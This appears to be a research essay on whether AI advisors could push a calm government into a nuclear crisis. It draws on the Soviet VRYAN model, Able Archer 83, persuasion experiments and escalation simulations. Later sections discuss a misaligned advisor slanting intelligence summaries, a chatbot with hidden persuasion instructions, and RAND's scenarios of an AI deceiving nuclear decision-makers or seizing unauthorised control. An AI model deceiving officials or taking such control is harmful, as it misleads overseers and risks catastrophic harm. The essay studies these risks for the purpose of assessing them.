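The KGB developed VRYAN during détente, the easing of relations between the superpowers in the 1970s. Some KGB officers at first expected the Soviet score to rise as the country's technology improved.

Relations then worsened for reasons unrelated to the computer. In 1979 NATO decided to station about 600 new missiles in Europe, and the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. In 1980 President Carter signed a directive on nuclear strategy, which Soviet military intelligence interpreted as preparation for a sudden first strike. A Soviet officer could also have accurately reported that American forces were practising surprise. According to a CIA study (1997), American-led naval and air forces operated close to the Soviet Union and used concealment and deception to defeat its early-warning systems.

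The Soviet armed forces also prepared for a surprise attack. Before 1980, missile submarines on duty had to be able to launch within four hours of an order. By the mid-1980s they could launch in 20 minutes. When Brezhnev died in November 1982, intelligence officers in at least two Soviet missions abroad went on alert until the funeral and watched for American military moves. In January 1983 the military added a readiness condition for a surprise attack already in progress.

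RYaN and many of these precautions began before 1984, the only year for which the Board gives a score. Bad scores may have frightened the leaders, or the leaders may have readily believed the scores because they were already frightened. In 1988 American intelligence analysts said only that the model's results may have contributed to the sense of urgency at KGB headquarters.

### Able Archer 83

Able Archer came at the end of a much larger series of NATO autumn exercises. In its script, which Miles describes in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Soviet forces had invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, then crossed into West Germany and used chemical weapons. NATO responded with nuclear strikes on Eastern European cities, and when those failed to stop the advance, it launched an all-out attack.

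NATO held a similar exercise every year, mostly for headquarters staff. In 1983, unlike in earlier years, it tested new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons and simulated a gradual rise to full alert, and some American aircraft reportedly taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. President Ronald Reagan and other senior leaders stayed out of the exercise to make clear it was only a rehearsal.

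The exercise ran from 7 to 11 November. Some accounts say it started on 2 November, but a letter reprinted by Unredacted (2017) cites an American after-action report to correct this. On 4 November, the Soviet air force had stopped all flights except intelligence missions, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. According to the Board, helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them, and some forces had orders to be ready within ten minutes at any time of day. Soviet aircraft also flew more than 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than during earlier Able Archers. On 8 or 9 November, Moscow told KGB offices in Western Europe to report on a higher state of alert at American bases and to look for signs of a coming nuclear attack.

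Leonard Perroots, the general who recommended against responding in kind, was head of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe and knew that Soviet air units had gone on alert. The Board called the decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". Nobody had told Perroots or the other officers involved that the Soviet Union might fear an attack, and American intelligence discovered some of the Soviet measures only weeks later. If American units had also gone on alert, KGB officers would have accurately reported the sign that Moscow had asked them to look for.

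If the Soviet alert was a response to a feared attack, Soviet leaders were in a nuclear crisis that American leaders barely noticed. Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, could not remember hearing about Able Archer at the time. But many historians doubt that Soviet leaders feared an attack that week.

### How frightened the Soviet leaders were

The Board had "little doubt" that Able Archer had genuinely worried the Soviets, but said it was hard to gauge how much. Nate Jones, a nuclear specialist at the National Security Archive in Washington, goes further. Miles quotes him as writing that the Soviet Union feared the exercise "could potentially be an actual planned nuclear attack".

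The best evidence that the Soviets were really afraid is how expensive their precautions were. In March 1984, for the first time since the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia, the Politburo decided not to lend army trucks and soldiers for the harvest. A factory in Chelyabinsk resumed building tank chassis, which it had not done since the Second World War. William Casey, the director of the CIA, told Reagan in June 1984 that costs like these made the Soviet expressions of concern look more genuine. Documents collected by the National Security Archive (2018) include a September 1984 letter in which the head of the KGB described its most important activity as "not to miss the real threat of a nuclear strike". The letter was secret, so propaganda meant for Western audiences would not explain it.

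But a government can spend heavily because it fears falling behind over the next decade, without believing that an attack is imminent. Andropov seems to have made this distinction. In July 1981, two months after starting RYaN, he privately told the head of the Stasi that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". He said that Americans were not building factories and palaces to destroy them, and that they wanted enough superiority to defeat the Soviet Union without fighting. He added that he might be wrong.

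Miles argues that no top Soviet leader took Able Archer for a real attack. East German officers knew the script in advance and told their government that it did not reflect NATO's view of the international situation. A Stasi spy at NATO headquarters reported no sign of preparations for war. The Politburo had held an emergency session after Soviet pilots shot down the Korean airliner in September, but its meetings on 15 and 24 November dealt mainly with domestic matters. Soviet forces also ended their alert on 9 November, just as the exercise reached its nuclear phase, which leaders would hardly have allowed if they feared it was hiding an attack.

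The end of the alert would be strong evidence if the date were certain. The Board says the alert was evidently over by 11 November, and that the pause in flights lasted until 10 November. The Politburo records are also less conclusive than they look, because Andropov, who had succeeded Brezhnev as Soviet leader, was seriously ill and away from the Kremlin. Miles counters that Andropov's security staff recalled no emergency visits to him, and that the officials who would have made them later denied there had been a scare.

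Those denials may not be reliable either. The Board reports that Sergei Akhromeyev, a senior Soviet general, was quoted in 1984 as saying that war was "imminent" and comparing the situation to the weeks before Germany's attack in 1941. Miles quotes the same general insisting in 1991 that nobody had considered war imminent.

Much of the case for a scare over Able Archer itself depends on Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain. He described the telegram of 8 or 9 November, but no copy has turned up, and KGB officers who worked in Washington don't remember such a telegram. Miles considers this a serious gap, though it is less serious because the KGB never opened its archives to historians. Other documents support Gordievsky's account of RYaN in general, but not the telegram.

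Soviet leaders therefore probably feared growing American superiority, and some feared that it might lead to a surprise attack. The evidence that they expected one in the second week of November 1983 is much weaker. Fischer, who also wrote the CIA's 1997 study, has moved toward this view. In the study, he judged that the fear was closer to genuine than to disinformation. In the later essay, he admits he was "mesmerized" by Gordievsky's accounts but still concludes that the fear of war was real.

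Even if Soviet leaders stayed calm, Able Archer may not have tested them very hard. Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, accepts Miles's argument but asks "how powerful of a 'match'" a familiar annual exercise could be. Their calm doesn't settle how they would have reacted to something stranger. Torigian also points out that Reagan came to believe the Soviets had been badly frightened, and that this was one reason he sought a steadier relationship with Moscow. If Miles is right, Reagan's belief was partly mistaken but still improved relations.

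### What the computer contributed

It is uncertain whether the leaders were afraid, and even less certain whether VRYAN caused any of the fear. The Board wrote that it was "not clear" how much the model drove Politburo thinking. The Stasi papers also cast some doubt on the technology. In October 1983 Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told the East Germans that the "central and fundamental decisions" about RYaN were still to come. Miles concludes that the whole effort was still a research project that no leader would have trusted as grounds for a nuclear strike.

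That conclusion fits the list of indicators better than it fits the older model. The Stasi papers mostly discuss how to process reports from abroad, and Soviet specialists could have been struggling with that while VRYAN produced its monthly score. But Jones, in *Forecasting Nuclear War*, describes a "primitive" computer system that the Soviet Union was still trying to use to calculate the balance of world forces. The model may never have worked as well as the informants claimed. Some officials also distrusted computers in general. In 1985 Vadim Zagladin, a senior party official, noted that American systems had mistaken flocks of geese for Soviet missiles and argued that the Soviet government should be just as sceptical of its own systems.

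Without VRYAN, Soviet leaders would still have faced new missiles in Europe, a hostile American president and a failing economy, so the model seems at most to have worsened an existing confrontation. But in one respect, the case supports the view that the danger can start in calm conditions. The KGB built the assumption that a stronger America might attack into VRYAN during détente, when its officers still expected good scores and the assumption did little harm. When the score fell, the same assumption turned a report of relative decline into a warning of war. A flaw like that could go unnoticed in an AI advisor for years, but something else would have to go wrong before it mattered.

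RYaN outlived the tension. In 1984 the KGB created 300 posts for it, more than at the height of the supposed scare, and the surviving monthly reports run until April 1989. There was no second scare. By then the leaders and their expectations had changed. Two of the men most convinced of the American threat left office in late 1984, when one was dismissed and the other died, and Mikhail Gorbachev took over in March 1985. In January 1985, when the acting head of the London office tried to discuss the programme with a friend at headquarters, the friend answered with a swear word. A report on Able Archer 87 correctly said that NATO had "simulated" the change from peace to war.

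The later years suggest that a large warning system is not enough to frighten leaders who do not expect an attack. But those years are a poor test of how false warnings affect leaders in calm conditions, because RYaN seems to have issued few. Vadim Bakatin, the last head of the KGB, dismissed it as "window dressing" that had been reduced to regular reports that no country was planning to drop nuclear bombs on the Soviet Union in the next few days.

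## What AI advisors are used for and how far they change minds

VRYAN gave the Politburo one number a month. Current AI advisors answer questions and draft text all day for staff at every level, so they have many more chances to mislead, though usually about smaller matters. Whether they could frighten a calm government depends on what officials use them for and how much AI-written text changes people's minds.

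### Where governments use AI advisors

Military targeting is the best-documented use. The US military's Maven Smart System combines data from many sensors to identify targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people during the Iraq war. In the 2026 war with Iran, American commanders reportedly used Maven to get information in minutes that once took hours or days. Israel has used AI to recommend targets in Gaza, and Ukraine uses it to combine battlefield data. Most other military systems of this kind are still in development.

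These examples come from wars in progress. A targeting system helps officers choose targets after their leaders have decided to fight, so it has little influence on whether those leaders expect a quiet rival to attack.

Intelligence agencies, whose work does shape such expectations, publish less about their use of AI, but they are clearly keen to adopt it. CIA director John Ratcliffe has said that the agency cannot wait until new technology is free of risk (DiMolfetta 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). The National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency are also changing how they work to adopt AI quickly (Collins 2026, *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*). Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that American intelligence could become obsolete without such changes. These sources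 are better evidence of the agencies' enthusiasm than of how analysts use AI day to day.

Elbaum and Panter (2025) report in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that the US government already uses large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to plan for scenarios and suggest courses of action. As an example of possible future use, they describe a staff officer at the American military headquarters for Europe who gives a model data on recent Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter Russia. An officer could do this during a calm period, but the request already assumes that the movements call for deterrence, and a model that simply answers it would leave that assumption unchallenged.

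Governments rarely disclose which parts of a briefing a machine wrote, so outsiders cannot tell how much AI text reaches presidents and prime ministers.

The clearest limit is on nuclear launch, where seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of the decision. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models may still shape the assessments and options that reach the people who decide. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a separate political declaration on military AI. It urges states to train their personnel not to rely on AI too much, but neither commitment rules out using AI for everyday analysis.

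| Use of AI | Do the nuclear pledges rule it out? | When it could start to do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to launch | Yes | After an alarm |
| Advising a leader on whether to launch | No, if a human decides | After an alarm |
| Suggesting responses to a rival's moves | No | Once somebody thinks a response is needed |
| Summarising and assessing what a rival is doing | No | At any time |

If an AI advisor could manufacture a nuclear crisis in peacetime, it would have to begin with everyday summaries and assessments, because nobody asks for advice on launching missiles when there is no crisis. Public debate concentrates on launch decisions, where a mistake would be worst.

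### What one conversation can do

Researchers have tested AI persuasion mostly on political opinions. One of the largest studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Their opinions moved about 9 points more than those of a control group.

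Some participants in the study only read a 200-word message written by an AI, which may be closer than a conversation to an official reading a briefing. Conversations with the same models were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than the messages. This implies that the messages alone moved opinion by about 7 points, which is most of the effect that conversations had.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of opinion change, and a model told to use facts and evidence was 27 percent more persuasive than one simply told to persuade. Further training for persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point of opinion change.

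The more persuasive models were also less accurate. Instructing one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to provide information lowered the share of its claims that were accurate from 78 to 62 percent. But the falsehoods do not seem to have made the models more persuasive, because a model instructed to make things up was no more convincing than one without that instruction. An advisor could therefore mislead its readers with a one-sided selection of true facts, which an editor would not catch by checking each fact.

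AI can also persuade better than skilled humans, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with elite debaters, including four world champions, and with professional canvassers. The AI moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than the canvassers. Its advantage seems to have come from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, against the debaters' 54, and when the researchers held it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Participants were also bad at spotting false claims. Their sense of whether their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it told them was inaccurate.

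These effects fade. In the 2025 study, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the 2026 study, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, while the human persuaders' effect disappeared. To make a government more suspicious over a long calm period, an advisor would have to keep renewing the suspicion, because it could not rely on a single persuasive report.

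### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

The best test so far suggests that repeated persuasion does little to make up for the fading. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), 3,160 American voters used a chatbot built for the study for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered an opening. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and some had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

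The hidden campaign moved support for a basic income by about 1 percentage point, which could have been chance, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the hidden campaign had a detectable effect, but only about a tenth as large as that of the open conversation.

It matters a great deal which of these results is closer to the effect of an AI advisor. Suppose nine officials vote independently on a military precaution, and each has a 20 percent chance of favouring it. The chance of a majority in favour is then 2 percent. If an advisor raises each official's chance by 1 percentage point, the chance of a majority rises to 2.4 percent. If it raises each official's chance by 21 points, the chance of a majority rises to 29 percent. Real officials influence one another, so these numbers are only a rough illustration.

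The hidden campaign had little effect partly because the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and four in ten participants in that group never saw it mentioned. An AI advisor on Russia would not have this problem, because analysts would open it to ask about Russia. But lack of opportunity is only part of the explanation. Participants whose conversations offered the most openings encountered more than twice as many of the arguments as those with the fewest, but their views did not shift further. Weekly surveys also showed no sign that the effect grew over time.

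A smaller experiment within the same study is closer to an analyst's situation. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had instructed to present social media favourably to some of them. This moved opinion about half as much as the open conversation about basic income did, and 60 percent of the effect remained three weeks later. So a hidden slant can change opinions on the very subject people came to discuss. This is probably the most useful persuasion result for judging an AI advisor, although opinions about social media are very different from beliefs about a rival's army.

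Users in the eight-week campaign rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than other users did and were slightly less willing to keep using it, but they trusted it about as much.

### From the public to officials

Participants in these experiments were members of the public who had little at stake. The closest evidence on officials comes from an experiment that Kahn and colleagues ran in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. Each cadet looked at a picture of an aircraft for a few seconds and judged whether it was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then offered an opinion, and the cadet could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 young people of similar education from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

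In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. The totals behind those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. The researchers estimate that when the AI was wrong, about 8 percent of cadets and 18 percent of the public followed it. Both groups were much more likely to ignore the AI when it was right, which they did in about 45 percent of trials.

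These results are mildly reassuring, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may partly explain them. But the cadets could check the answer themselves against a guide to wing and tail shapes, and no such guide exists for a rival government's intentions. The cadets were also students, not generals or ministers.

The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answers when the researchers described the advisor as extensively tested, whether it was an AI or a human. Trusting a tested advisor more is sensible, but it would also give more influence to a misaligned system that had passed its tests. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more mistakes of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Several calm years of good advice could therefore make an advisor's users less careful.

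Unlike most participants in the persuasion experiments, officials have other sources of information. An analyst who reads that China is preparing a blockade can ask a colleague, another agency or an embassy. Knowing the subject may also help officials resist persuasion, although perhaps not much. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew a lot about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew little.

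In another respect, officials may be easier to mislead than the experiments suggest. In the experiments, the AI had to change opinions that participants already held about familiar policies, whereas an analyst who asks a chatbot what a ship is carrying may have no opinion yet. As far as the public account shows, the chatbot in the case of the Chinese ship gave the analyst a needed answer without having to change the analyst's mind. Experiments on political persuasion do not measure this kind of influence, which may matter more in intelligence work.

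### What models recommend, in calm and in crisis

Several researchers have instead used simulations to study what AI models choose when they play or advise a government. Nearly all these simulations begin in a crisis. An early exception is a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, in which AI models ran eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Some runs began with an invasion or a cyberattack, but others had a neutral start. Elbaum and Panter report that all five models escalated early on from every starting point, including the neutral one, and that none de-escalated over the course of a simulation.

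This result is weaker evidence than it first appears that AI advice could create a crisis from calm, because the design encouraged action. Every country had to choose from a list of 27 options every day, while real governments do nothing about their rivals on most quiet days. One model also played all eight countries in each run, so no cautious human could choose not to retaliate when provoked. The models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, are also several generations old.

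Elbaum and Panter repeated the neutral version with Mistral 7B, a small model. Under its default settings, it took an average of 0.08 nuclear actions per country in each run, or about six across ten runs with eight countries. Making the model's output less random cut the average escalation score by up to 48 percent. Asking it to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57 percent and eliminated the nuclear actions, though some escalation remained in every version.

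They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. That may be right for a model that escalates by default, since its user can correct this with a sentence or two of instruction. The conclusion is less reassuring for a misaligned advisor, which might not respond to the same instruction.

The other simulations cover only crises. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three newer models played the leaders of two nuclear superpowers in 21 games, all of which opened with a crisis. In 95 percent of them, both sides made nuclear threats or put their forces on alert. The models had eight ways to make concessions, from a minor gesture to surrender, and never used any of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline, but in all of its games with one. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so their effect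 is hard to isolate. But the pattern suggests that time pressure makes AI advice more dangerous, which fits the view that advisors mainly exploit existing crises.

Payne also had the models predict each other's next moves. In two games with deadlines, Google's Gemini predicted restraint just before GPT-5.2 attacked. Both times, Gemini underestimated a real danger, which is the opposite of a false warning.

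In the broader Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, Jensen and colleagues gave eight models 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and collected about 380,000 answers. Half the scenarios concern escalation, and all of those take place in a crisis or conflict. In them, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use between 8 and 23 percent of the time, almost always a threat. Recommendations varied with the country being advised. On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers for North Korea and about 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of these differences may reflect the countries' real strategies.

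The answers were also unstable. When the researchers asked the same model the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43 percent of cases. The language of the prompt can also change the answer. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked models to advise a country that was already winning a simulated contest and could destroy a defenceless opponent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a nuclear launch 40 percent of the time in English and never in Japanese, but five of the nine models tested recommended one most of the time in both languages.

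To manufacture a crisis, an AI advisor would have to change what a calm government expects, which would take weeks of advice slanted in the same direction. Unstable advice is also a serious fault, but a model that recommends a threat one day and restraint the next gives its readers a reason to doubt it.

These simulations measure what models choose, but none had a human official read the advice and decide whether to follow it. A model's willingness to escalate matters only if people act on its advice.

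### Would leaders defer to a machine?

Sceptics doubt that an AI advisor could persuade leaders to enter a confrontation. Going to war is the gravest decision a leader makes, and a leader who gets it wrong may lose office or die. Leaders also tend to trust their own judgment and a few familiar people. Some experts at RAND's 2017 workshops could not imagine anyone letting a computer influence decisions about escalation.

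The West Point results give this view some support. The cadets were excited about AI, but on balance they disagreed that it was more accurate than humans, and they ignored good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. Experienced crews have also overruled machines. Kahn and colleagues write that when the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this. The case shows that people under pressure do not automatically defer to a computer, and that refusing to defer can be disastrous.

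An AI advisor can influence leaders who have never used it, though the sceptics are probably right that few leaders would mobilise an army because a chatbot told them to. In *AI and Expertise*, a CIA counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin describes intelligence as decision-makers delegating "their senses and sense-making". A president cannot attend another government's meetings or inspect its missiles, so other people gather the information and do much of the interpreting. If those people use AI to translate, select and summarise the information, the president depends on the AI without having decided to trust it.

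The officers who prepared to board the Chinese ship were acting on an intelligence report, as they do every day, rather than deferring to AI. They may not have known that a chatbot had supplied the crucial detail. An omission would be even harder to notice, like what the generals apparently left out when they told Nawaz Sharif about Kargil. An AI that condenses a hundred reports into one page has to omit nearly everything.

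Sceptics can answer that staff can stop an advisor's claims as well as pass them on. Analysts compare sources, editors ask questions, and in the case of the ship somebody checked again before the boarding began. How well this works depends on how often the advisor makes slanted claims. Suppose it makes one every working day, and analysts accept wrong advice about as often as the West Point cadets did, roughly 8 percent of the time. About 20 of its 250 claims would then get through in a year. Analysts would reject the other 230, and they might well start to question the system that produced them.

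Twenty misleading details spread over a year would not amount to a warning of war. They would matter more if they all supported the same conclusion about one rival, and if an analyst later used them to explain a real event, such as an unusual military exercise. The leader would then hear a trusted analyst's honest opinion and have no reason to ask what a machine had contributed to it.

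## The steps from calm to a nuclear alert and the time they take

After a leader hears a trusted analyst's worrying opinion about a rival, much more would have to happen before nuclear forces went on alert. Misleading advice could manufacture a nuclear crisis only if six conditions held, and several of them depend on people who never read what the advisor writes.

### Six conditions

| What would have to be true | Who decides it | The advisor's influence |
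|---|---|---|
| The advice reaches people who matter | Officials who choose their tools and sources | Strong, once an agency uses it every day |
| Those people come to suspect the rival | The same officials | Considerable |
| Other advisors do not overrule them | Colleagues, other agencies, allies | Some, if they use the same system |
| The state takes a precaution that the rival can see | Political and military leaders | Indirect |
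| The rival reacts in a threatening way | The rival's leaders | Almost none |
| One side changes the readiness of its nuclear forces or threatens to use them | Leaders on either side | Indirect |

An AI advisor has the most influence over who reads its work and what those readers come to suspect. An advisor that an agency uses every day already has an audience, and the persuasion experiments suggest that slanted answers can shift people's opinions on subjects they ask about. It has less influence over colleagues who have their own information. In the case of the Chinese ship, a second look by officials was enough to stop the boarding.

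Leaders and generals decide which precautions to take, and a rival government decides how to react. An AI advisor could directly influence that reaction only if the same system, or a closely related one, also advised the rival. That seems unlikely for Washington and Beijing, but less so for smaller nuclear powers that import their AI.

The conditions need not arise in this order. In June 1980 American bomber crews started their engines while staff doubted the warning, so a state can take a precaution without much suspicion. Frightened leaders might also choose a nuclear alert as their first precaution. Their country would then be in a nuclear crisis before the rival had done anything, although such one-sided crises seem less likely to turn violent.

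### How little belief a precaution needs

The most important steps are the visible precaution and the rival's reaction. The precaution matters because leaders may take one even when they think an attack is very unlikely.

Let K be the number of times worse it would be to lack a measure when an attack comes than to take it when no attack is coming. If p is the chance of an attack, the measure is worth taking when

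p × K > 1 − p, or equivalently p > 1 ÷ (K + 1)

The table below applies this rule to a quiet week. As before, the starting chance that the rival is preparing an attack is 1 in 100,000, and each independent report is ten times more likely if the rival is preparing one than if it isn't. The values of K are invented.

| Measure | K | Chance of attack that justifies it | Independent reports needed |
|---|---|---|---|
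| Extra reconnaissance | 2,000 | 0.05% | 2 |
| Cancelling leave and moving some units | 200 | 0.5% | 3 |
| Calling up reservists | 20 | 5% | 4 |
| Striking first | 0.05 | 95% | 7 |

As before, three reports bring the estimated chance of attack to 1 percent, which is enough to justify moving some units. It takes five reports to reach a 50 percent chance and seven to justify a first strike.

The table also supports the view that calm protects governments, because extra reconnaissance is the measure that requires the least belief in an attack. Suppose it would detect real preparations nine times out of ten. If it finds nothing, the odds of an attack fall by a factor of about ten, which cancels out one report. Three reports and one search that finds nothing leave the chance at 0.1 percent, too low to justify moving units. But the search only helps if leaders wait for the result. In 1967, Egyptian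 troops began entering Sinai on the same day that General Fawzi left for Damascus to check the Soviet warning.

Leaders who understood the whole sequence would also be slower to act, because a needless precaution might provoke the rival. Suppose being caught unprepared causes 200 units of harm and moving troops needlessly causes 1. If the move also has a 5 percent chance of starting a crisis that causes 100 units, its expected harm rises from 1 to 6. The probability of attack that justifies moving troops then rises from 0.5 to about 3 percent, and leaders need four reports instead of three to reach it.

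No cabinet calculates like this, and the figures show only that a false report can have serious effects even if it convinces nobody that an attack is likely.

### What changes when the rival reacts

Until the rival reacts, the alarming reports are false, and a good check could show this. Once the rival moves its forces, the satellites, embassies and allies that could have contradicted the false reports would confirm that the movement is real.

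Leaders might move some units when they think the chance of an attack is 1 percent, then learn that the rival's units are moving too. If they treat such a report as ten times more likely when an attack is coming than when one is not, their estimate rises to 9 percent. A second report of the same kind raises it to 50 percent. Both reports are accurate, and the advisor need not have written either of them.

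The leaders would be making a mistake, because a rival alarmed by their precaution might move its forces whether or not it had been planning an attack. The movement is therefore weak evidence of its plans. To see this, the leaders would have to remember what they had done and imagine how it looked from the other side, which is hard even for professionals. In 1967 Israeli analysts knew that Israel was not massing troops against Syria and gave too little thought to what Egypt might believe.

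The rival's leaders know they were not planning an attack, so they may struggle to think of an innocent reason for the other state's precaution. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, in which what one state does to protect itself can look to another like preparation for an attack.

Reactions can also die down. If each side answers the other with a measure 80 percent as large as the one it saw, the tenth reply will be about a tenth the size of the original precaution, while at 120 percent it will be about six times the size. Much of the disagreement about calm is about this ratio. Governments on good terms would presumably answer with smaller measures than they saw, because they can more easily believe a harmless explanation and can telephone to ask for one.

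The record is thin, but it mostly suggests that rivals commonly react to precautions with restraint. American aircraft took off during the false alarm of 1979, and the best-known Soviet response was an irritable letter. In 1983 General Perroots advised against matching the Soviet alert. After President Yeltsin activated the nuclear briefcase in 1995, no American alert is known to have followed, although the Americans could hardly have seen the activation at the time. The precautions of 1938 and 1967 drew dangerous reactions, but in both cases the reacting state had reason to expect trouble with the other state or its ally. A sequence that began in calm would probably be most likely to stop at the rival's reaction.

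### Multiplying the chances

If each of the six conditions had a 50 percent chance of holding once the previous ones had, the chance of all six holding would be 0.5⁶, or about 1.6 percent. At 80 percent each, it would be about 26 percent. Nobody knows the real figures, and a range this wide can make a manufactured crisis look either remote or alarmingly likely.

One improbable condition can keep the total probability low. If five conditions each have an 80 percent chance and the sixth has a 5 percent chance, the total is again 1.6 percent. So if a calm rival would react threateningly only one time in twenty, even an advisor that everyone believed could not push the total above 5 percent.

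Repeated attempts have the opposite effect. With ten independent attempts at 1.6 percent each, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.016)¹⁰ ≈ 15 percent

But the conditions are correlated. The same suspicion that makes officials believe a warning also makes their colleagues less likely to object and their leaders quicker to take precautions, and the rival is often suspicious too. Suppose relations are suspicious half the time and trusting the other half, and each condition has an 80 percent chance of holding in suspicious periods and a 20 percent chance in trusting ones. Each condition still averages 50 percent, but the chance that all six hold is 13 percent, about eight times the earlier figure.

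Almost all of that danger comes from the suspicious periods. In the trusting ones, the chance that all six conditions are met is 0.2⁶, or about 1 in 16,000. This is perhaps the best arithmetical case that an advisor can only exploit an existing confrontation, because calm would make every condition less likely at once. But the argument depends on being able to tell which kind of period it is. Relations between the United States and Russia in late 2026 look trusting between the presidents and suspicious among their staffs, and different conditions depend on different people.

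Attempts are not independent either, which usually lowers the chance that at least one succeeds. A warning that fails because the president's chief of staff is sceptical will probably fail again next month for the same reason. Suppose one government in ten is receptive, with a 16 percent chance of success per attempt, and the other nine are immune. The average chance per attempt is still 1.6 percent, but the chance that at least one of ten attempts on a randomly chosen government succeeds is 8 percent, compared with 15 percent if the attempts were independent.

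A failed attempt can also affect whether the next one succeeds. Officials who catch a false warning may stop listening to its source. But a warning that nobody recognises as false can seem correct even though no attack follows, as in 1938, when many observers concluded that Czech firmness had prevented an invasion.

The combined probability depends on how many conditions the analyst chooses to list. Splitting each of the six into two and giving each half a 50 percent chance would cut it from 1.6 to 0.02 percent, even though the actual danger would be the same. The calculation is therefore more useful for finding the condition most likely to fail than for estimating the overall danger.

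### RAND's study of AI and extinction

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025) examines whether AI could use nuclear weapons to wipe out humanity. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed the project, worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician, and describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it with scenarios about nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate. They examined whether an AI could succeed, without assessing whether it would try.

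The nuclear scenario covers three ways AI might lead to the use of nuclear weapons, according to passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*. A government might deliberately bring AI into its decisions about nuclear weapons, an AI might deceive the decision-makers, or it might gain unauthorised control. The study divides deception into "hard" disinformation, such as manipulated technical data, and "soft" disinformation, such as messages about an adversary that convince leaders a nuclear strike is necessary. Soft disinformation closely resembles the misleading advice considered here.

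RAND found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction" through nuclear weapons. Vermeer explains that even if an AI could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads held by the nine nuclear-armed states, it could not hit everyone or irradiate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. Some people would therefore survive, whether or not leaders detected the AI's deception.

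The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that studies threats to humanity's survival, emphasised this point in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), published a month later. It argues that RAND treated both deception and unauthorised control as serious risks, and declined to call them existential only because one nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. It also objects that an AI need not kill everyone to take control, citing the Netherlands, a country of 9 million that surrendered in 1940 after Germany bombed Rotterdam and killed about 1,150 people. The comparison omits the fact that the German army had already invaded. The Observatory also doubts that researchers can predict which methods a much more intelligent system would choose.

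A commenter on the reply defended RAND, pointing out that it had deliberately considered only extinction and was not offering reassurance about nuclear war. That seems fair. Researchers still disagree about extinction. Euronews' *Malicious use of AI may end humanity by 2100, study says* (2026) reports that a Lancet study in October 2026 counted nuclear war among the threats that could end humanity by 2100. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) reports that the study's authors thought the likelihood low.

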